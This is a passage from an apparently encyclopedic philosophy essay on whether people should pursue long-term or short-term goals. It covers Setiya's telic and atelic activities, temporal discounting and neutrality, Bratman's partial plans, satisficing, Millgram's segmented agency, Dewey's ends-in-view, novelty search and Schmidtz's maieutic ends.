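Disappointment after reaching a goal doesn't by itself show that the goal was a pretext. The woman who has finished her town history may well feel flat the week after it comes out, but she wanted the town to have a history, and now it does. Her mood would show that the book was a pretext only if she had written it to improve her mood. Sisyphus is a special case because nobody, including him, has any use for a rock at the top of a hill.

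Even if the paradox is real, none of the remedies Landau finds in philosophy and religion is to adopt shorter goals. One is to pursue something nobody can fully reach, such as complete knowledge, or God in Judaism, Christianity and Islam. This is the longest kind of goal there is. Others are to act from duty, so that doing one's best matters more than succeeding, and to do things for their own sake. He also includes determinism, since people who believe they must act as they do may stop worrying about whether their goals deserve the effort.

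Setiya (2014), in *The Midlife Crisis*, gives a version of the problem that depends less on how success feels. He distinguishes *telic* activities, such as walking home or writing a book, which aim at an end point and are over when they reach it, from *atelic* activities, which have no such point. Someone out for a walk can stop, but she has nothing to complete and is already doing what she set out to do.

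According to Setiya, something is wrong with a life in which the activities that matter most are all telic, meaning that they aim at an end point which completes them. A scientist solves one problem, then moves on to another and solves that. Each is worth solving, but by solving it she finishes something that gave her life purpose. He compares this to making friends "for the sake of saying goodbye". The philosopher John Stuart Mill was brought up by his father to reform the world. He had a breakdown at twenty, after realising that he wouldn't be happy if all his reforms came about at once. There were plenty of injustices left to fight, but he had devoted himself to a task whose success would leave him with nothing to do.

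Setiya takes the problem from Arthur Schopenhauer, who thought that people swing between the pain of wanting what they lack and the boredom of having nothing to want. Harry Frankfurt later gave avoiding boredom as a reason to have final ends at all. Setiya thinks Schopenhauer exaggerates the pain. The scientist can enjoy making progress and can find new problems. But he is troubled that she can replace her purposes only by using them up.

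### Shorter goals or atelic ones?

Choosing smaller goals would make less depend on each one, but it wouldn't solve this problem, because small goals are telic too. A woman who takes up a new project every season has to find a new purpose four times a year, while a surgeon in training may go ten years before she has to ask what comes next. Setiya says that a new job or love affair, pursued as another thing to achieve, will at most distract people from the problem. He also says that some people escape the crisis because their ends are so large that they don't notice they could finish them.

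One advantage of small goals is that finishing one takes away little of what a person lives for. When the woman has repainted her room, she can start training for a race. If Mill had brought about all his reforms, he would have lost nearly everything he lived for. This is a good reason not to depend on a single telic goal, but it doesn't answer the complaint about the whole pattern, since she could still look back on forty finished projects and wonder what they were all for.

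Setiya's remedy is to care more about atelic activities. This may not require doing anything different. A man who studies Aristotle in order to write an essay can instead write the essay in order to study Aristotle, which need not end when the essay does. He can't avoid telic activities altogether, because even spending time with friends requires doing *something* together. Nor must he think finishing the essay is worthless, since telic ends can also be worth pursuing for their own sake.

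The remedy doesn't favour a short horizon, because atelic activities can last an afternoon, like going for a walk, or a lifetime, like studying philosophy or living decently. The good teacher Steinfath describes has a lasting end of this sort.

Kauppinen, in *Against Seizing the Day*, doubts that finished projects leave a person's life in the way Setiya describes. A philosophy degree may show a student which questions are worth asking and make her better at answering them. Mastering a piece on an instrument prepares a learner for a harder one. Such projects keep doing a person good after she completes them. Kauppinen accepts the complaint about goals people pursue just to tick them off, such as having visited Paris. His reply therefore works better for a series of connected projects than for unconnected ones such as a race, a room and a language exam, though it could also apply to a runner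 whose races get longer.

He also doubts that atelic activities can make a life meaningful. Someone who gives up on projects to go for walks, smoke weed and hang out with friends may enjoy himself, but his life gives him little to be proud of. And Kauppinen thinks it incoherent to work hard on a philosophical problem for the sake of philosophising while believing that it makes no difference whether one solves it. This objection applies to people who think that telic ends are worthless, which Setiya expressly denies. The objection about pride is more serious, although a hedonist, or anyone who cares more about enjoying life than about its meaning, can dismiss it.

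Kauppinen suggests distinguishing walks from atelic projects that someone can do well or badly. Once people have dug a canal, it stays dug, but the good done by a woman who runs a dog shelter depends on her looking after the dogs every day. She will never complete this work, so success won't leave her without a purpose. In *Doing Valuable Time* (2018), Cheshire Calhoun had argued that long-term commitments can get in the way of things people value doing now, and running the shelter will certainly take up some weekends the woman could have enjoyed in other ways. But if the trouble with goals is that people finish them, commitments like hers are a better remedy than a rapid succession of small goals.

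### Should later times count for less?

The main reply to people who would ignore their future is temporal neutrality. In *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, Sidgwick stated it as "Hereafter *as such* is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now". He allowed that present and future goods may differ in value because of risk, and that a later good may be worth more because the person will be better able to enjoy it.

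Thomas Nagel tried to explain why in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). Suppose a woman knows that she will be in Italy next year and will then have a reason to speak Italian. Nagel thinks she has a reason to start learning it now, whether or not she currently feels like it. If she sees no such reason, he thinks she is failing to treat next year as just as real a part of her life as today. Rawls, who wanted people to plan for the whole of life, added that a person should choose so that she will have no cause to blame herself later, even if bad luck ruins her plans. Her older self then can't complain that her younger self ignored her.

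An example shows how someone could fail this test. A man of thirty can spend a year of evenings either enjoying himself, which would be worth 10 units to him, or learning the piano, which he would find neither pleasant nor unpleasant. If he learns, playing will give him 4 units in each of the following ten years, or 40 in total, so a neutral person would learn it. But this man halves the value of anything for each year he has to wait. To him, the playing is worth 2 + 1 + 0.5 and so on, which comes to just under 4, so he chooses to spend the evenings enjoying himself.

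A year later, the pleasant evenings are over. If he looks ahead, the playing he has missed would now be worth 4 + 2 + 1 and so on, or just under 8. He still discounts the future just as steeply, but he wishes he had learned, and he will go on wishing it for the rest of his thirties.

A present-aim theorist can reply that the man's wishes at thirty-one give him no reason to act at thirty. He would have a reason to avoid the regret if he cared at thirty about how he would feel later, but he doesn't, and whether he ought to is what is in dispute. The regret also depends on how he values the past. A commenter on *Rationality versus Short Term Selves*, a LessWrong post that defends short-term choices, pointed out that a steady discounter would have no regrets if he applied the same scale backwards. Last year's evenings would then count double, at 20, and easily outweigh the 8. This is consistent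 but strange, because he would have to think that a pleasant evening matters more the longer ago it was.

This man can't be called irrational for incoherence, because halving the value every year never reverses his preference between two future goods as they come closer. Many people's preferences do reverse. George Ainslie, an American psychiatrist, argued in *Breakdown of Will* (2001) that people typically discount *hyperbolically*, which means that value falls sharply over the first short delay and more slowly after that. In a simple version, a good of size A that is D days away is worth A ÷ (1 + D). Suppose a student can go to a party worth 50, or stay in and study for an exam whose benefit, three days later, is worth 100. Ten days before the party, she values it at 50 ÷ 11, or about 4.5, and the exam at 100 ÷ 14, or about 7.1, so she plans to study. On the night, the party is worth 50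 and the exam only 100 ÷ 4 = 25, so she goes out.

She has acted against her own earlier plan and will probably regret it. One can see a problem here without believing in temporal neutrality. But the problem affects short-term goals as much as long-term ones, since the plan she abandoned was less than two weeks long.

### Objections to neutrality

The best argument against neutrality comes from Parfit's work on personal identity. He thought what matters in a person's survival is psychological connection, such as memory, intention and character, and that these connections weaken over time. A woman of thirty may have more in common with some of her friends than with herself at eighty. If so, she may be justified in caring less about her life at eighty because those connections are weaker, rather than because it is further off in time.

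*Rationality versus Short Term Selves* applies this idea to the marshmallow test, in which psychologists offer a child one marshmallow now or two if she waits. People usually resemble who they were ten seconds ago more than who they were four months ago, so a child who eats the marshmallow may be acting rationally for the self that is closest to her. But she will hardly change in a quarter of an hour, and the argument is much stronger over fifty years than over the delays in which people usually show impatience. Commenters on the post suggested a better defence, which is that the child may not trust the experimenter. If she thinks she has only a 40 per cent chance of getting two marshmallows, waiting is worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 of a marshmallow, and even a child who gives the present and future equal weight should eat the one she has.

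David Brink, an American philosopher who defends neutrality, replies to the comparison with other people by appealing to compensation. A woman who gives up her Saturday so that a stranger can have a better one gets nothing back, but if she does it to have a better Saturday herself next year, she also gets the benefit. This is a good reason to treat the two cases differently, provided that she is still the same person in the way that matters. She plainly is after a year, but Parfit's doubt applies again after fifty, and Brink can't answer it without explaining why a weaker connection is still enough.

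Parfit also gave a case in which almost nobody is neutral. A patient wakes up in hospital and can't remember whether he had a painful ten-hour operation yesterday or will have a painful one-hour operation later today. Most people would hope that they had already had the ten-hour operation, although this means more pain in their lives as a whole. A defender of neutrality can call this hope irrational or apply the principle only to times that a person can still affect. The narrower principle is enough for choosing goals, since nobody can change the past.

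### What neutrality leaves open

If neutrality is correct, the man with the piano should count his later years in full, but he should still choose short pleasures if they would add up to more, like the neutral person who preferred five hundred good weekends to a book. He could also spread his time over the piano, chess and a garden if that would be better still. Neutrality determines how much weight he should give each year, but not how many goals he should have or how long they should be.

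The Socrates of the *Protagoras* weighs all times equally, but he could still accept much of what the Cyrenaics said. He values planning only because it brings more pleasure, so he could agree that happiness is just the sum of particular pleasures and that a life needs no aim beyond them. He would object only to choosing a smaller pleasure because it comes sooner, as in the trip to Las Vegas.

Anyone arguing from neutrality to long-term goals would have to show that a life can be worth more than the sum of its moments. David Velleman argued for this in *Well-Being and Time* (1991). He asks readers to imagine two lives with equal amounts of good and bad, one that begins badly and steadily improves and another that begins well and declines. Many people think the improving life is better, and if they are right, a life's value depends partly on how its parts fit together. Strawson's Episodic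 people may not be inclined to agree. Those who do agree have some reason to want their efforts to lead to something better, but a runner whose races improve every season could satisfy that wish without ever planning more than three months ahead.

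## The case for partial plans and replaceable goals

Most people plan parts of their future and leave the rest open. They sign a lease for a year, start a degree, or agree to meet a friend on Thursday. Bratman (1987) built a theory around such plans in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*. He asked why people form intentions about the future at all, when they could wait and do whatever seems best at the time.

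His main answer is that thinking takes time. Someone with unlimited powers could compare all her options afresh at every moment. But a woman with ten errands can do them in 3,628,800 different orders, and at one order a second she would need six weeks to consider them all. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, point out that the world also changes while she thinks. The longer she deliberates, the more likely her assumptions are to be out of date when she finishes.

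### How plans save thought

Michael Bratman and the artificial intelligence researchers David Israel and Martha Pollack set out a design for practical reasoning that would suit either a person or a robot. Suppose a woman decides to go to a meeting this afternoon. She now has to work out how to get there on time. She can ignore anything that would make her miss it, such as a long lunch across town. She can also assume she will be there, and arrange to see a colleague in the same building afterwards.

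The woman's plans save thought in this way only if she can carry them all out together, given what she believes, and works out the means in time. She also mustn't keep asking herself whether to go, because then she would deliberate as much as if she had no plan.

In the design, when a new option turns up, she first checks whether it fits her existing plans. If it does, she considers it on its merits. If it doesn't, she dismisses it without weighing it up, unless it is of a kind she is disposed to take seriously, such as an escape from danger or an unusually good opportunity. She compares options of that kind with what she had planned, and may still decide to keep to her plan.

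She will therefore sometimes dismiss an option she would have taken if she had thought about it, but this can be worthwhile. Suppose a woman writing a history of her town gets 50 offers in a year that conflict with that work, and needs two hours to consider each one properly. Accepting two of them would be worth 20 hours of her time each. If she considers all 50, she spends 100 hours to gain 40. If she ignores them all, she gains and loses nothing. But if she has a rough sense of what is promising, and considers only 12 offers, including the two good ones, she spends 24 hours to gain 40.

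The difficulty comes when thinking takes little effort. Suppose it is better on average not to reconsider, but today the historian has a free evening and can see that reconsidering would improve her choice. Keeping to the plan then looks like stubbornness. In a review of Bratman's *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, Elijah Millgram explains that this problem led Bratman to add a different defence of planning. Bratman now argues that people care about governing their own lives, and that for human beings this involves having plans and keeping to them. So the historian has a reason on each occasion to do as she planned. In *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), he asks whether people who reflected on the requirements of planning would go on accepting them.

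Millgram doubts that people care about self-government as much as this defence needs. They read novels about being swept away by passion, have children, take jobs under arbitrary employers, and rearrange lunch at the last minute. He also observes that a battalion commander under orders makes a mistake if his plans are inconsistent, apparently the same mistake a self-governing person would make. Bratman's original argument is better. It justifies having plans and mostly leaving them alone, without requiring the historian to waste her free evening.

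### Why the plans should be partial

A plan can leave some of a person's time open. A woman may plan a lecture in the morning, a meeting after lunch and a trip to collect her child from school, without deciding what to do between the meeting and the school run. A plan can also leave open how to carry it out. In an example from Bratman and colleagues, someone plans to buy a book but hasn't decided how to pay. Because she hasn't committed to paying in cash, she can spend all her cash on lunch and use a credit card for the book. Every detail she settles rules something out, so she shouldn't settle details without a reason.

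A person usually has less reason to plan in detail the further ahead she looks. People can't foresee most changes in their circumstances, so Bratman and colleagues think very detailed plans for the far future will often be of little use. Some decisions have to come early. A future surgeon must study the right subjects at school and get into medical school years before she can operate, so she needs a plan that covers at least ten years. But hardly anything she does at twenty depends on whether she will retire to the coast, so she gains little by deciding that at twenty.

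Steinfath identifies three coordination problems that plans help solve in Bratman's theory. People have more desires than they can satisfy at once, they have to satisfy some before others, and they have to fit in with what other people are doing. All three can require plans that last for years. When a couple take out a mortgage, for example, each relies on the other to keep paying. But these are reasons to plan particular undertakings. Steinfath notes that Bratman doesn't extend the theory to plans for a whole life, and nothing in it seems to require this. A woman can have a mortgage, a child and a half-written book, each committing her for a different number of years. As long as she can manage all three, she doesn't need a larger plan that contains them.

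Rawls's life plans are also vague about the later years, so he and Bratman differ less than it may seem. But Rawls uses life plans to define a person's good, while Bratman treats plans more like tools, and a person can stop planning once more planning wouldn't be useful. Bratman also denies that merely deciding to do something makes it worth doing, so his theory can't show that anyone ought to have long-term goals, only how to pursue the ones they have other reasons to adopt.

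### Planning without predicting

Even a partial plan seems to require some forethought, because it would be odd to plan to study Latin for ten years while knowing that one always gives things up after a month. Chrisoula Andreou (2004), in *Instrumentally Rational Myopic Planning*, argues that people can often skip this forethought. *Myopic planning* is her term for forming an intention about the future without considering whether one will carry it out, or will have reason to. For example, someone intends to finish a paper tomorrow when a moment's thought would remind her that she has to spend the day on urgent chores. Andreou sets aside the separate question of caring less about the future.

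Andreou defends the practice by describing a person who predicts her own conduct only when she needs to. Before putting money into a bond fund with a stiff penalty for withdrawals in the first six months, this person should ask whether she is likely to want the money back by then. She needn't ask if she can withdraw at any time without charge. Andreou also gives everyday examples. She sits down intending to watch one television programme and doesn't try to work out whether she will stop after one, since staying up late would do her little harm. While waiting for a bus she may have missed, she resolves to leave earlier in future, and she loses nothing if she breaks the resolution.

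Andreou's most striking case is Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make her ill for a day. If she forms the intention, she gets the money before the afternoon and keeps it even if she doesn't drink. She can therefore foresee having no reason to drink, and it is hard to intend something while being sure that one won't do it. According to Andreou, a person who makes predictions only when she needs them can form the intention because it benefits her whatever she does later, without asking whether she will drink. Andreou admits that this wouldn't work for someone who always has a theory of rationality in mind. Most people offered a million dollars for an intention would probably think about the next afternoon, but the argument doesn't depend on this case.

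The bond fund is the more useful comparison for long-term goals. A man who enjoys his Latin lessons from the start can begin without predicting whether he will still be taking them in ten years, because he loses nothing by stopping after one. Surgical training is more like the fund with the penalty. Suppose the training takes 30 units of effort and money, most of which a student must put in before she can tell whether she will finish, and the career is worth 100. She then needs roughly a 30 per cent chance of finishing to make the training worthwhile, so she ought to think about whether she is the kind of person who will finish.

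### Doing enough

Someone who has begun a long project must decide each day how much time to give it. In *Acting and satisficing* (2015), Sergio Tenenbaum, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, shows why this can be difficult with the example of Mary, who wants to run a marathon and also likes to sing. She has no exact deadline and no exact number of minutes she must train. At any moment she would rather sing for one more second than go out for a run, and one second makes no real difference to her chances. But if she chooses this way every second for a year, she will never run a marathon, and she would much rather run one than do all that singing.

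Tenenbaum concludes that Mary can act irrationally over the year without making a mistake at any particular moment. At each moment she may either do what she most prefers or train, but over the year she must train often enough. Training all the time would also be a mistake, because she wants to sing. If she wants as much as possible of both, her ends conflict and she has to revise them. The simplest revision is to aim for an amount of each that is enough for someone who also does the other. She can't aim for the most singing that her training allows, because there is no exact second at which more singing would ruin her preparation, or none that she could identify.

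Philosophers call settling for what is good enough *satisficing*, and they often defend it as a way of saving trouble. A man selling his house may reasonably accept $150,000 because waiting for a better offer would make him anxious. But if a buyer let him choose between $150,000 and $160,000, he would be foolish to take the lower price. People who think rationality requires getting the most can explain both judgements, since they can count anxiety as a drawback of waiting. Tenenbaum's argument is more ambitious because it doesn't rely on such drawbacks. Mary would face the same problem even if she could calculate instantly and never got tired.

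A defender of maximising can reply that one second does make a tiny difference. Suppose 100 hours of training would raise Mary's chance of finishing from zero to 90 per cent, with every second contributing equally. Then each of the 360,000 seconds adds 0.0000025 to the probability. If finishing is worth 1,000 units to her, a second of training is worth 0.0025 units. She should therefore train if a second of singing is worth only 0.001 units.

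Tenenbaum thinks that people's ends don't usually include such figures. Mary could produce some if someone asked her enough questions about hypothetical trade-offs, but he sees no guarantee that her answers would correspond to anything significant. His view is plausible for singing and running, but less so for a student who has to score 60 per cent in an examination and has taken several practice papers, because the student can estimate fairly well how much another evening's work would help.

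Mary could also use a partial plan. If she decides to run every Tuesday, Thursday and Sunday, she no longer has to look for the exact moment when she has sung too much. Other days might have worked just as well, but any reasonable schedule is better than none.

By this standard a person can pursue several long-term goals without giving all she has to any of them. The standard doesn't determine how many to pursue, or which should come first. Tenenbaum says that giving his children's education priority over growing sunflowers requires a further attitude beyond having both ends. Because "enough" is vague, people can also easily excuse themselves for doing too little. If Mary decides that one run a fortnight is enough, she will find out on the day of the race whether she was right. A man who wants to be a good father may not find out whether he has done enough until much later, if ever.

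### Lives in segments

Bratman, Andreou and Tenenbaum mostly discuss people who know what they want and have to organise themselves to get it. Millgram (2013), in *Segmented Agency*, argues that people often have to replace their goals and standards altogether. He calls human beings "serial hyperspecializers". Other species adapt to a way of life by evolving different bodies, but humans adapt by learning, so one person can take up several highly specialised ways of life in turn. Millgram calls these ways of life *niches*, and most of his examples are social roles. An academic philosopher, for instance, learns which journals matter and which departments have the best reputations. She can make plans in her niche because these things change slowly, but if she leaves it, much of what she learned may be useless.

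Millgram directs this against Bratman's later work, in which people govern themselves by lasting policies about what to treat as a reason. He imagines a German-Jewish professor in the 1930s whose policies are to take his old supervisor's advice, ignore outlandish rumours and not let politics affect his career. These policies had been sensible, but now the rumours are true and the supervisor tells him that things are bound to get better. If the professor drops his policies and flees, he is thinking for himself as much as anyone ever does, but he isn't applying any policy he had before. Millgram concludes that a theory of plans and policies is at most half of a theory of how people run their lives.

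Philosophers usually answer by suggesting a broader policy, such as stopping to think in an emergency. Millgram replies that people can't always recognise an emergency, and that stopping to think is the wrong response to some of them. Nobody can have thought carefully about circumstances she never imagined, so a policy that covered everything would be thoughtless. He adds that some very able people tried and failed in the 1980s to make machines intelligent by giving them rules for every situation. He also cites a memoir by a man named Chesnow, whose parents did not survive the war. Chesnow's father had a thriving business in one of the Baltic states and passed up chances to emigrate before the war began. He later compared himself to a monkey that reaches into a cage for a banana and can't get its hand out because it won't let go.

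People also change niches in ordinary circumstances. A child moves through school, perhaps to university, and then to a job, and a plan she made at eight would serve her badly at thirty. Since she can't always tell from her existing plans when to move on, Millgram thinks people rely on signals such as boredom and frustration. Someone who follows these signals well may discard her old goals and even most of her memories. He compares her to a butterfly, which is the same animal as the caterpillar but has little in common with it psychologically. On Parfit's view, she might have reason to care less about a later self so unlike her. Millgram thinks she still has a stake in that later self, because the change can be exactly what she needed.

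This argument supports choosing most goals to last about as long as a niche does. Millgram says that segments of a life are rarely shorter than several years, so the argument doesn't favour a new project each season. It doesn't require people to keep changing, either. Millgram compares the ability to change niches to the body's ability to break down its own muscle during starvation, which a fortunate person may never use.

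Millgram's examples don't show how often people have to replace all their standards at once. Some commitments last through a change of niche. A woman who leaves philosophy for journalism at forty may still raise her children by the same standards. Boredom can also be a bad guide. Nearly everyone who learns the cello gets bored at some stage, and anyone who quit whenever they got bored would miss the goods that Mintoff thought people could find only by devoting years to something. Millgram accepts that signals like boredom can mislead. His criticism counts more against a plan for a whole life than against partial plans, which people can let lapse when they leave a niche. Bratman allows people to revise their policies, and he doesn't claim that policies are the only way to govern oneself.

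### Ends that change along the way

The American philosopher John Dewey thought that goals also change within a single activity, as people learn what it takes to achieve them. In *Democracy and Education* (1916), he wrote that an aim begins as "a mere tentative sketch", and that people test its worth by trying to achieve it. He called such an aim an *end-in-view*, an outcome that a person foresees and uses to guide what she is doing now. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), he compared ends to targets. People set up targets to make shooting more effective and more interesting, rather than shooting because targets happen to exist.

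Suppose the woman writing her town's history learns that a fire destroyed the mill's accounts, and then finds four hundred letters by people who worked there. On Bratman's theory, she would normally keep her goal and look for another way to reconstruct the accounts. Dewey would encourage her to ask whether she should publish the letters instead, because what she has learned about the means gives her a reason to reconsider the goal.

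Dewey argued in *Theory of Valuation* (1939) that people can't know what an end is worth until they know what they would have to give up to reach it, a point he had made against the revolutionary Leon Trotsky the year before. He illustrated it with Charles Lamb's comic story about the origin of roast pork. A house burns down with some pigs inside, the owners discover that the pigs taste delicious, and people start burning down houses whenever they want pork. It's reasonable for them to like pork, but they value it without considering the houses they destroy to get it.

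One problem is that a person who can always revise her end never has to admit failure. If the historian produces only a tidy box of index cards, she can say that is what she came to want. Dewey could answer that an end-in-view is a response to some lack or difficulty, so people can check whether the revised end still deals with it. If the difficulty was that nobody in town knew anything about its past, publishing the letters would help, but a box of cards in her study wouldn't. This answer is less helpful for ends that don't begin with a difficulty, such as playing the cello.

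### Searching without an objective

Someone might go further than Dewey and try to do without an end-in-view. The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley (2011) tested a version of this idea in *Abandoning Objectives*. They simulated robots that had to find their way through a maze. A program generated a population of robots, let each one move for a fixed time, scored it, and used the higher-scoring robots to produce slightly altered offspring, repeating the process over many generations.

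In one version of the experiment, a robot scored more points the closer it finished to the exit. In the other, which Lehman and Stanley called *novelty search*, a robot's score was the average distance between where it finished and the 15 nearest places where other robots had finished, regardless of how far it was from the exit. A robot that stopped in a corridor where many others had finished might score 2, and one that stopped in a corner no other robot had reached might score 30.

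The harder of their two mazes was *deceptive*, meaning that the spots that looked closest to the exit were in dead ends. To get out, a robot first had to move away from the exit. Lehman and Stanley ran each method 40 times, testing up to 250,000 robots per run. The search that rewarded closeness to the exit found a way out in 3 runs, and novelty search did so in 39. A third version, which picked parent robots at random, succeeded in 4. On the easier maze, the two main methods succeeded every time, but novelty search needed about 18,000 robots on average, compared with about 56,000 for the search that rewarded closeness.

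In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), Stanley and Lehman generalized from results like these. They think objectives work well for modest aims but tend to mislead for ambitious ones, because the steps that lead to a great achievement seldom resemble it. Vacuum tubes made early electronic computers possible, but the people who developed the tubes weren't trying to build computers. An inventor who wanted a computer and judged every project by its resemblance to one would have ignored vacuum tubes.

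The maze is evidence that closeness to a goal can be a terrible measure of progress towards it, but not that people shouldn't have ambitious goals. Lehman and Stanley had one themselves, since they wanted a robot to reach the exit and counted a run as successful when one did. They also treated two robots as different only if they finished in different places, which is the kind of difference that matters in a maze. A person who looks for new experiences also has to decide which differences matter, and could spend years on ones that don't, such as the differences between restaurants.

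Walls helped novelty search too, because they limited the number of new places a robot could find. When Lehman and Stanley opened a gap in the outer wall, robots could wander off indefinitely and still score well. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 of 100 for the search that rewarded closeness. Most people's lives are more like the maze with the gap, and a person can't try thousands of careers. Novelty search is a better model for a scientific community than for one scientist, because a community can succeed even if most of its members finish in dead ends.

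Later researchers confirmed some of these limits. In *When Novelty Is Not Enough*, Giuseppe Cuccu and Faustino Gomez (2011) found that rewarding novelty alone was no better than rewarding success on a task with far more possible ways to behave. But using novelty to keep the population varied improved the search for success. Stephane Doncieux and colleagues (2019) argued in *Novelty Search: A Theoretical Perspective* that, in the long run, novelty search comes to resemble picking evenly at random from all possible behaviours, which would explain why it does well when there are few kinds of behaviour to try. Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune (2015) combined the two approaches in *Illuminating Search Spaces by Mapping Elites*. Their method divides solutions into many kinds and keeps the best one found of each, including kinds that currently do poorly.

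A person with an ambitious goal can keep it and still make time for work that doesn't obviously lead there. How much time depends on how well she knows the steps to her goal. A surgeon in training knows which examinations come next, so she can measure her progress well by counting the ones she has passed. A novelist who hopes to write something unlike any existing book can't list the steps in advance, and the short stories she writes for fun may help her more than another draft of chapter one.

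## Can adopting a long-term goal be justified without circularity?

The novelist and the surgeon in training already have long-term goals. For someone who has none, the first question is whether she has any reason to adopt one.

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to write a history of her town. If she already cares about something the history would bring her, such as her neighbours' respect, she has a reason to write it. But then the history is only a means, and she should drop it if running the summer fair would win their respect sooner. If the history would serve nothing she already cares about, she has no more reason to write it than to collect stamps, and taking it up seems arbitrary. She will care about the history once she has begun, but using that as her reason to begin is the circular reasoning that Perplexed complained about.

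This dilemma doesn't arise for instrumental ends such as paying off a house, because it doesn't matter that they are only means. It does arise for final ends, even short-term ones, since a woman who wants to swim in the sea just for the swim can't give a further reason either. But the swim takes an hour and she knows she will enjoy it, while the history will take ten years, and whether she enjoys those years depends partly on whether she comes to care about the history.

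Hume held that reason cannot justify final ends, and most social scientists who study rational choice assume the same. In the early 1990s, the American philosophers Harry Frankfurt and David Schmidtz looked for a way to avoid this conclusion. Both started by observing that having final ends is useful.

### The use of having final ends

In *On the Usefulness of Final Ends* (1992), Frankfurt argued that final ends are useful, as means are, because a person who values something for its own sake has something worth doing.

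Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, describes someone who wants each thing only for the sake of something else. Such a life could keep a person busy, but Frankfurt thinks it could never fully satisfy anyone, because it would give no sense of achievement. A person who cared about nothing would be worse off, because she would be bored and have no reason to do one thing rather than another. Frankfurt thinks boredom is more than an unpleasant feeling. It dulls a person's attention, and he believes people resist this for something like the reason they resist dying.

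Frankfurt thought that a life spent doing an enormous amount of good by pressing a button, with no other meaningful activity, would be less meaningful than a life spent on a smaller good that took complex and varied work. This gives people a reason to want demanding goals, and to that extent it favours large ones.

But a steady supply of small goals can also keep boredom away, and large goals can be boring. Someone who spent ten years writing a town history would spend many afternoons copying out parish registers. A writer in Philosophy Now reports being even more acutely bored by self-imposed tasks, and notes that Cheshire Calhoun doubts whether boredom is always about a lack of meaning.

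Even if Frankfurt is right that people need final ends, they may not be able to get them by deciding to. In his later lectures, he says final ends come from love, by which he means caring about something, such as a person, a tradition or an ideal, for its own sake. Love doesn't result from weighing up reasons. Parents, for example, usually find their children valuable because they love them, not the other way round. Like Slote, he thinks people can't love at will, though he allows that they can sometimes make love more likely.

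Frankfurt also thinks that nobody can work out from scratch what to care about. A thing is important only if it makes a difference that is itself important. To know whether the difference is important, a person would have to know whether that difference makes an important difference in turn, and so on without end. Frankfurt concludes that she can stop only at something she already cares about, and that she can't begin to ask what deserves her concern if she sets all her concerns aside.

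Moran (2007), reviewing another of Frankfurt's books in *Review Essay on The Reasons of Love*, agrees that the woman has to start somewhere but denies that this makes her inquiry circular. Scientists also start with unproven beliefs and standards, but they would beg the question only if nothing they found could lead them to revise those beliefs. Similarly, a man may start by caring more about tennis than about his work, then change his mind as he notices what satisfies him in each and how each fits with other things he values. He can give reasons for caring about his work without proving that everyone should care about it. If Moran is right, the woman needs some existing concerns to start from, but she may end up with new ones.

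### Choosing an end and pursuing it

In *Choosing Ends* (first published in 1994), Schmidtz argues that people often choose their final ends for reasons. His main example is Kate, who as a teenager has no idea what she wants to do with her life but wants to settle on a career. She chooses medicine, becomes a surgeon, and comes to pursue surgery for its own sake. Schmidtz calls her goal of settling on a career a *maieutic end*, meaning an end that a person achieves by coming to have other ends. The word refers to midwifery, since people give birth to new ends in achieving the old one.

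An obvious objection is that if Kate chose surgery in order to have a career, surgery is a means to a career and not a final end. Schmidtz answers that her reason for *choosing* an end need not be her reason for *pursuing* it. He says he writes partly because he loves to write. Developing that love may have helped him get a job at a research university, and he may even have known at the time that good things happen to people who love writing. But it doesn't follow that he writes today to further his career. If he did, he would lose all desire to write when he retired.

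Someone who becomes a surgeon only for the prestige has no reason left to operate if she stops wanting prestige. Kate no longer has her teenage goal either, but that is because she achieved it, and surgery still matters to her. She may still value having a career without having to pursue one. Schmidtz compares this to his car, which he always values but has to chase only if the parking brake fails on a hill.

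Kate therefore seems to escape the dilemma. Her choice wasn't arbitrary, because it served something she already wanted, but what she chose isn't just a means.

This works only if people can come to value something for its own sake because it is useful to do so. Nobody can do that on demand, even if the billionaire in the toxin puzzle offered them a million dollars to love surgery by midnight. But Kate spends years with patients and in operating theatres, and Schmidtz says that people usually grow into a commitment like hers step by step. Frankfurt could agree, since he accepts that people can make themselves more likely to love something. Kate went to medical school because she wanted a career, and she came to love surgery because of what she found there.

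To show that the resulting devotion is real, Schmidtz asks what would happen if Kate lost what she had chosen. Before she married, she wanted someone to share her life with and thought there were plenty of possible husbands. Then her husband dies in a car accident. If she had loved him only in order to have someone to live for, she could start looking again. She can't, because she misses him in particular. The example is convincing about marriage, but careers vary more. Some people who lose one feel bereaved, while others are soon happy in a different job. The attempt to grow into an end can also fail, as when a man chooses law hoping that he will come to love it and is still doing it for the money at fifty.

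Kate might also be unable to tell whether surgery or some other career would be better. Schmidtz compares her to someone buying a car when no model is clearly the best. At some point, further comparison isn't worth the effort, and the buyer should pick one. Suppose Kate thinks surgery and teaching each have a 60 per cent chance of becoming work she loves, which would be worth 100 units to her, and that either would be worth 10 if it remained just a job. Each then has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 10 = 64. Another year of thinking might raise the chance to 62 per cent and the expected value to 65.8, but if she loses 5 units by spending the year undecided, she would end up with 60.8, which is less than 64. She should therefore choose now, even if she has to toss a coin.

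The 100 in this sum depends on what Kate already wants. She would like work that she loves, so the chance of finding it counts in favour of choosing. Perplexed's objection still applies to someone without any such wish, such as a man who enjoys his morning swims and his dinners with friends and doesn't want anything to devote himself to. If he trained as a surgeon, he might come to love the work and be glad he had trained, but he will never miss it if he doesn't train. To give him a reason to train, Schmidtz would need to show that he does want something to live for, and that swims and dinners aren't enough.

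### From survival to things to live for, and back

Schmidtz thinks the goals of finding a career, a spouse or a cause are all forms of one general end, finding things to live for. He offers three models of where this end comes from.

1. People simply have it. They choose their other final ends in order to have something to live for, and can give no further reason for wanting that.
2. People simply want to survive. Having things to live for strengthens their will to live, so they have a reason to look for them.
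3. People begin by wanting to survive and look for things to live for, as in the previous model. Once they have found some, they want to survive in order to pursue them. Survival is no longer something they want for no reason.

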